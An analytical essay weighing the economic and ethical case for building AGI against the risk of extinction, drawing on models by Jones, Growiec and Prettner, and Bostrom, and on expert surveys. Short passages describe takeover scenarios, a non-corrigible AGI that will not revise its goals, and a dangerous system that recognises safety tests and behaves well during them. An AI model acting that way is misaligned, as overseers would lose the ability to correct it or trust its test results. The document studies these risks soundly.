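Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI than the United States if it brought them large gains in living standards. This is plausible because the same extra income does more for a poor family than for a rich one. But in the models, everyone's income grows at the same rate, which might not happen with a real AGI.

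The exact cut-offs are much less reliable than the general point. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3, at about $11,100. Taken literally, the model implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Much of the world's population lives on less, and there is no reason to think they would agree. Jones chose his numbers to fit the average American, so we can't use them to decide how much risk a farmer in Malawi should accept, or what humanity as a whole should do.

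### Extinction that comes later

Jones's second model has one moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that behaves well at first and destroys humanity decades afterwards. They study "transformative AI", which does every economically valuable task better than people and so amounts to AGI. Their estimate of the risk has four parts:

P(catastrophe) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start. Finally, p₄ is the probability that an AGI with good initial goals is "non-corrigible", meaning it will not correct them when circumstances change or people learn something new. If all four are 50%, the total risk is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

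They describe several ways such a takeover could end badly. An AGI might give no weight to human survival and divert the energy and materials people need to other uses. It might pursue nearly everything people want but leave out something vital, such as fresh water, or include something lethal, such as an irresistible drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed. Or the AGI might stop working after people had come to depend on machines they could not run themselves.

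Growiec and Prettner then compare total discounted utility with and without a takeover. They argue that explosive growth requires a takeover, because human decisions would be too slow for an economy run by machines. In their main case, consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% a year without one. Gamma is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%.

This comparison leaves out a future that Growiec and Prettner themselves describe, in which AGI arrives, people stay in charge, and growth is faster than today but not explosive. In their calculations, the alternative to a takeover is growth at the historical rate. A planner who could have the moderate gain without risking a takeover would have less reason to gamble than their figures suggest.

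Even so, their results set extremely strict limits. Building AGI is worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, it must be at least 196 years away for AGI to be worth building. The two figures are closely related because, at a discount rate of 3%, the years after the 196th make up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

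Other kinds of delay give similar answers. If non-corrigibility would lead to extinction after 50 years, its probability must be below 1.2%, on top of an immediate risk of 0.003%. If the danger keeps rising as people consume more, Growiec and Prettner conclude that nobody should build AGI, because any acceptable risk is too small to distinguish from zero in their calculation. If the danger levels off, it must settle at no more than about 0.009% a year.

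The table shows how their results change with gamma, at the same discount and growth rates. The last column repeats their calculation for immediate extinction with a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's models.

| Gamma | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk | The same risk with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
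| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 8% |

The last two columns differ greatly when γ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, below which people die, and assign zero utility to a life at that level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost 85 cents a year, which is impossible. With γ = 1.5, that multiple also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones.

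If current consumption is instead 16 times subsistence, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The acceptable risk then rises from 0.28% to 16%, and certain extinction becomes acceptable after about 63 years instead of 196. So most of the apparent disagreement with Jones comes from the value assigned to a year of life, and very little from the economics of AI. The 0.28% figure is therefore not good evidence that AGI must be almost perfectly safe to be worth building.

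Not building AGI is best in several of the other cases. With γ = 2, an immediate risk of 0.003% rules out building it, though this result has the same weakness. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of only 0.2%, a future without AGI already has infinite value, because growth adds to utility faster than discounting reduces it. Building AGI would then be the worse choice if it made extinction certain by any date, however distant. But with less extreme assumptions about both discounting and extinction, γ = 0.7 can favour building AGI at almost any risk.

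They also calculate how much people should pay to make AGI safe, using log utility. It would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With consumption growing by 30% a year, living on an eighth of it sets people back only about seven years, so the result is roughly equivalent to accepting a seven-year delay to avoid that risk.

### Objections to a single planner

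Jones himself raises the objection that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are equivalent to the planner because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. With 8.2 billion people, both mean 820 million deaths on average. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that taking their view seriously could lower the break-even risk.

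It is worth taking seriously, because the two cases are equal in his model only if the population never recovers from a disaster. If a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation in the model is a tenth smaller than it would have been. In reality, survivors can have more children, and after a century or two the population might be as large as if the disaster had never happened. Extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild the population. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner (2025) write in *The Paradox of Doom* that reproduction can partly or fully insure against individual deaths but not against the end of the species.

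They conclude that people who expect extinction have less reason to care about the distant future, which makes them more impatient and less willing to pay to prevent extinction. This may help explain why societies spend so little on avoiding catastrophes, but it does not show that societies are right to do so.

Another problem is that a break-even risk applies to one decision, whereas developers may release a long series of increasingly powerful systems. Ten releases that each carry a 4.9% risk add up to a 39% chance of extinction. Harsimony warns that a society that keeps applying a generous limit will eventually be ruined, and that the risk must shrink quickly over time for humanity to have a lasting chance of survival. Jones's formulas support some of this caution. If consumption doubled, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would fall from 7.1% to 3.6%, because people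 would have more to lose and less to gain.

Finally, no such planner exists, and people differ in how much risk they would accept. In Jones's simple model, a person with log utility wants to run the AI for 40 years, while a neighbour with γ = 2 wants to stop after four and a half. The neighbour cannot opt out of the risk if the AI keeps running. Jones suggests in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may also feel compelled by their rivals to go ahead. Humanity could then take a risk that most people would have refused, even if everyone agreed on how likely a catastrophe was.

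## Longer lives, people alive now and future generations

Jones found that longer lives could justify far more risk than extra wealth could. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his whole analysis on lifespan and finds much higher limits on acceptable risk. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born later, even a tiny risk can seem too high.

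About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence, because his argument requires only a system capable of those medical advances. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but refusing it is also dangerous. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Yampolskiy has used.

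### Why the limit is 97%, or 33%

World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that level permanently, remaining life expectancy would be 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

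Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x and otherwise brings this medicine. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1%

If the new treatments added only 20 years, a successful launch would give people 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would be much lower:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 60 = 33.3%

This calculation uses the same break-even formula, with years of life in place of dollars. In the first case, each person could gain 1,360 years (G) or lose 40 (L), so G / (G + L) is 97.1%. L is so small because the calculation counts only the early deaths of people now alive as the loss from extinction.

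Bostrom also allows for life to become better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year today, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model would be misleading. The model shows only that people would live longer on average.

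### The best time to launch

The choice is not only between launching now and never launching. Safety research might reduce the risk over time, but people keep dying while they wait for it. Bostrom's formula for the best delay amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's death rate of 2.5% a year (one in 40), m₁ is the death rate of 0.07% after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level every year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19%.

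Waiting a year gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying too soon to benefit. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting also makes the launch five percentage points safer, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year removes slightly less than two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime.

The table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks. The second column follows from the formula.

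| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
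| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14 years where the table has 31, but its own formula gives 31.)

The longest delays come when the initial risk is very high and safety work is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little. Most of the delays are under ten years, and the risk at launch can still be very high. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best policy in this model is to launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

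### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then discounts future years at 3%, next assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and finally lets additional years lose value as a life gets longer. The delays in the next table are his, for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The column for launching now or never applies his formulas to that simpler choice.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
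|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years losing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only 33. The 97% limit therefore depends on people valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year.

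A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't always outweigh the risk. Even if that life were infinitely good, waiting would be best whenever the risk was above 34% and falling by 10% a year, because the delay would improve people's chances of reaching it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for it.

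Bostrom values extra years of life using a gamma of 0.26, taken from health economics. This gamma applies to length of life and is not comparable with Jones's gamma for consumption. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. A person with a gamma of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept a 40% risk of death for the same prize, which still seems very bold. A more cautious person might accept at most a 10% risk of death for each doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is just over five doublings, so the highest total risk this person would accept is about 42% instead of 97%, even without discounting. Bostrom tries gammas only up to 0.35, so his claim that risk aversion changes little does not cover people this cautious.

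The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old might expect to live ten more years and a 20-year-old sixty, each with a constant death rate to match. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the simplest version of the model is after about four months for the older person and almost 13 years for the younger one. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain.

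Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have less time to wait for a safer one. The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, the young have the stronger claim because they have not yet had those 70 years, and this favours caution. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He attributes its appeal to the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value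 more years after living for centuries.

### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

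In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives but before anyone deploys it widely, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by less than a quarter in the five years before AGI arrives and by about half in the first 1.3 years after. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%.

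If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% or 50% would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 50%, skipping the five years would raise the risk at launch from 20% to about 26%. People accept the extra risk in this model because fewer of them die of other causes before the launch.

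The strategy depends on the burst of safety progress, and the rates in the scenario are assumed rather than measured. It also works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he lists many ways either might backfire. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or an exemption for national security might push it into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and make later progress more sudden. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These dangers are plausible, but some of them are reasons to design a pause carefully rather than avoid one.

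Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit comes from launching early when the tests go well and waiting when they go badly, so the benefit disappears if the developer ignores bad results.

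### Objections about lifespan and medicine

Some readers on LessWrong suspected that the 1,400-year figure had determined the results. Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even if the risk of catastrophe were high, and that his fuller models do not depend on it in the same way. Calculations with a 3% discount rate support him, since replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the limit only from 44% to 45%. Assuming a smaller medical gain has more effect, and a life expectancy of 100 years would lower the limit to 27%.

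The models also assume that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe based on that average would be 77%, but nine people in ten would have risked their lives without receiving the treatment. Another reader pointed out that the models leave out suffering risks, such as permanent servitude after a badly managed launch.

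Better medicine might also arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason to wait. Suppose AGI were available today with an 80% risk, and other research had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. The best pause would rise from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. One critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The missing estimate matters because launching early is far more attractive if superintelligence is the only route to a much longer life than if it is one of several.

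### Children, the survival of the world and consent

A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, even if an earlier one would give her a better chance of surviving. Bostrom replies that children also love their parents and might want an earlier launch to save them, so these wishes roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives who are all alive now, but it does not cover people who want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom accepts that many people want this, but says it belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he has not carried out.

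Even a modest concern of this kind changes the results. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch moves from 8 months to 11 years away. Each person's life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Someone who expects to live for a thousand years might well accept that trade.

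How much people care about distant generations is disputed. In the same discussion, a defender of Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. A critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, whereas a strict person-affecting view would count only its effects on people already alive.

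Like Jones's planner, Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of humanity. Another reader objected that most people would find a plan to kill that many monstrous, even if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected numbers match, and that the plan would produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived. Both are good reasons to reject the plan, and they mean that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to take the gamble.

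The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects mainly to the lack of consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. It compares developing superintelligence to surgery, but a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, whereas a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone.

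Bostrom answered a similar complaint by arguing that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He also thinks the decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process, so it is useful to know which decision to push for. His first point is fair, but calculating the odds does not give a developer permission to operate.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, since he can tell readers who take the paper as a case for speed that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did say on LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, and that it might be one component of a more complex position. In the paper, he also denies that his analysis supports any particular policy, but he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion, so Häggström's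 worry about how policymakers will read the paper is understandable. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that they would accept 20%.

### The impersonal view

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical waste*. He argues that advanced technology could allow an enormous number of people to live happily across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes a vast number of possible lives. He concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should still put safety before speed, because it matters more that humanity eventually reaches such a future than that it gets there soon.

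The reason is how long the future could last. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay would use up one hundred-millionth of that time. Raising the chance of permanently losing that future by one percentage point would reduce it by 1% on average, or ten million years. On these assumptions, it would be worth waiting up to ten million years to make the launch one percentage point safer.

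This reasoning also accounts for people who die during the delay. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim from 2013 that cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that the future is worth 10¹⁶ lives or more, over a million times the number of people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If each of them would otherwise have lived for 1,400 years, the loss equals about 1.2 billion ordinary lives of 70 years. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about one in 8 million. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

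The impersonal view does not support waiting for ever. If humanity needs advanced technology to reach this enormous future, giving up that technology permanently would be a loss on the same scale as extinction. On this view, the permanent ban on superintelligence that Yampolskiy wants could be a grave mistake, unless humanity could reach that future without superintelligence.

Both views have difficulties. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Anyone who thinks the second war would be far worse because nobody would be left to rebuild is giving weight to more than the people killed.

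*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* discusses a further problem with these views. Suppose parents can have either a child whose life will be barely worth living or a different child whose life will be wonderful. Neither child exists yet, so a simple person-affecting view implies that the parents do nothing wrong by choosing the first. Some philosophers accept this result, and others have devised broader versions of the view that avoid it. The impersonal view has a different problem, since it can require people alive now to make huge sacrifices for people who may never exist.

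### How large is the far future?

Even someone who accepts the impersonal view might doubt that the future is worth 10¹⁶ lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if humanity faces a high level of risk, reducing that risk is less valuable, because surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards.

If every century after this one carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last roughly another 500 years once it survives this century. Cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of civilisation. If the later risk is only 0.1% a century, the same cut is worth about 1,000 years. For it to be worth ten million years, the later risk must fall to about one in ten million a century and stay there.

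The case for an astronomically valuable future therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon become very low. *High risk, low reward* concludes that the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Superintelligence might make it true. Bostrom expects that a safe superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. But if the future is safe only because of superintelligence, anyone who counts that future among the things humanity could lose should also count it among the benefits of building superintelligence.

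In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad identifies three related errors in calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. Some calculations assume that an action lowers risk for the whole of the future, although it may help only for a limited period. Some ignore background risk, the other dangers that would remain. Others neglect population dynamics, for example by assuming that humanity will fill all the space available to it, when people might choose to have few children. He finds that correcting these errors brings the value of reducing risk far below the leading estimates.

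His argument weakens the claim that a tiny cut in risk outweighs everything else, but extinction would still be a major loss. If civilisation lasted only another 500 years, with world population steady at 8.2 billion and people living for 80 years, about 51 billion people would be born, six times as many as are alive today. That is a lot of lives to risk on a launch that people could make safer by waiting.

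### Precautions for the sake of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe, even without considering the far future. In their view, democratic governments could not base policy on arguments from the far future, because those arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for very small reductions in risk.

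Reducing the risk of catastrophe can be worth a great deal even if only people alive now count. With about 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million for each statistical life, cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would be worth roughly $3.4 trillion, counting only Americans alive today. The value of a statistical life suits this calculation better than the 15% one, because the change in risk is small.

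Shulman and Thornley defend large precautions, and Bostrom a large gamble, on behalf of the same people. They differ because Shulman and Thornley weigh safety against money, whereas Bostrom weighs it against the deaths of people who might have lived for centuries if the launch had come sooner. Spending more on safety research without delaying the launch would be justified under both approaches. A long delay is harder to justify to a person who is already 80, unless she also cares about what happens after her death.

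## How likely catastrophe is thought to be

The break-even risks calculated so far range from less than 1% to 97%, so using them to decide whether to build AGI requires some idea of the actual risk. Premise 3 is that building AGI carries a real chance of catastrophe. Most AI researchers who have answered surveys agree, but individual estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Surveys, tournaments and company heads

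The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. The median was 10% in a second group, which considered only cases in which people failed to control advanced AI, and 5% in a third, which considered only the next 100 years. The means were higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high answers.

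Forecasting tournaments tend to produce lower figures. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that compared forecasts from experts on various dangers with those from superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports a far wider gap in a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

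The newest expert figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold well short of extinction.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
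| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, concerned group | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
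| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people killed | By 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people killed | By 2100 | 10% |

People who run AI companies often give higher numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. His estimate, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), includes misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself, and he gave no date. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of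 humanity", but gives no probability from him.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reports that some people dismissed this as marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But a company in that position also has good reasons to play down the danger, so it is hard to know which way self-interest distorts these statements.

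### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, and AI researchers are experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting. The researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

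The answers also depend on wording in ways that make little sense. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the second question covered only extinction caused by losing control of AI, yet it produced a higher figure than the first, which covered extinction caused by AI in any way. Another question asked researchers to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the first extinction question, even though that question did not assume that such AI would ever exist. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times apart depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

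Reporting can add further errors. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panel members what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. The institute corrected its report.

The results also depend on who chose to answer, and only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it looked up demographic details of many people who did not respond, to check whether the sample was representative. That check is useful, but it can't show whether people who worry about AI were more willing to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect could be. It put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard talk on the subject, whose median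 answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

The bias could also run the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. When Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked researchers open questions, most of their concerns were about more immediate social problems. This is compatible with the other surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still spend more time worrying about something else.

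AI models' estimates of the risk do not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the researchers' question to 241 models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models learn from much of the same human writing, so their agreement largely reflects a shared source rather than independent judgments.

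These figures cannot show whether the risk is 2% or 10%, although in several of Jones's calculations that difference would decide whether the value of AGI outweighs the risk. They are better evidence against certainty. Anyone sure that the risk is negligible, or that catastrophe is inevitable, needs an argument strong enough to overcome the disagreement of many informed people.

### What safety tests can show

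Tests of current models provide more direct evidence, but about a narrower question. They can show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or that it sometimes deceives its users. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerously capable.

Passing a safety test is less informative than failing one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system passes a set of tests 95% of the time while a dangerous one passes half the time. A pass lowers the estimate to 5.5%, whereas a failure raises it to 53%. If a dangerous system can recognise the tests and behave well during them, so that it passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.5%.

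Repeating the tests helps, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar trials. An AI that millions of people use could still fail every day at that rate. The larger problem is that extinction would probably require a system more capable than today's laboratory systems, acting in circumstances that no tester can safely reproduce. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence about particular weaknesses of 2026 models, but they can't be used to calculate a probability of extinction.

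### Russell's asteroid standard

Russell thinks the risk of extinction from AI should be no greater than background risks such as a large asteroid impact, roughly one in 100 million a year. Every estimate of extinction or existential catastrophe in the table is far above this. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50,000 times Russell's limit. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 works out at more than a thousand times the limit. People who disagree about AI risk should therefore agree that AI does not meet this standard, unless they think the risk is much lower than the sceptical forecasters do.

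Whether the standard is reasonable is a separate question. Russell estimates the gain at $674 trillion a year. Refusing that sum to avoid a risk of one in 100 million a year would imply valuing humanity's loss at more than $8 trillion for each person alive. Delaying AGI to make it safer could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Reducing a one-off risk from one in a million to one in 100 million would save about 8,000 existing people on average. Almost as many people die every hour from all causes, so if AGI could prevent most of those deaths, the extra safety would justify a delay of only an hour or two.

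Counting future generations could justify a stricter limit. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, as Bostrom once suggested, a risk of one in 100 million a year means losing 100 million lives a year on average, so even Russell's limit might be too loose. But AGI might also make many of those lives possible.

Consent is a better justification, because most people have not agreed to the risk. A company that adds a 5% risk clearly needs their permission, while one that adds no more danger than asteroids already pose hardly does. Regulators already accept much less risk than the break-even formulas would justify. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make safety measures compulsory.

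The choice of background risk also matters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. Subtracting their figure for AI leaves roughly 0.6%, although subtracting medians is only approximate. This remaining risk is about 1 in 13,000 a year, thousands of times the asteroid risk, and comes mostly from human-made dangers. If AGI could remove most of it, a limit based on asteroids alone would forbid some systems that made humanity safer overall. Russell's figure is easier to defend as a condition for imposing a risk on people without their consent than as the result of weighing risks against benefits.

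### The risk that comes with the gain

Some people think that AI is fairly safe because they doubt it will ever become very capable. They may be right, but an AI too weak to transform the economy would not bring Russell's $14 quadrillion either. Let q be the probability that AGI is possible, and p the probability that building it then leads to catastrophe. If both the gain G and the loss L depend on AGI, the expected value of trying to build it is

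q × [(1 − p)G − pL]

The value of q affects how much is at stake, but not whether the sum in brackets is positive. If someone puts the total risk of catastrophe at 1% but gives AGI only a one-in-ten chance of ever working, their estimate of the risk if it does work is 10%, which is the figure to compare with the break-even risk.

Members of the 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. AI experts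 forecast economic growth of 5.3% a year in a similar rapid scenario, so faster progress is expected to bring both more growth and more risk of catastrophe.

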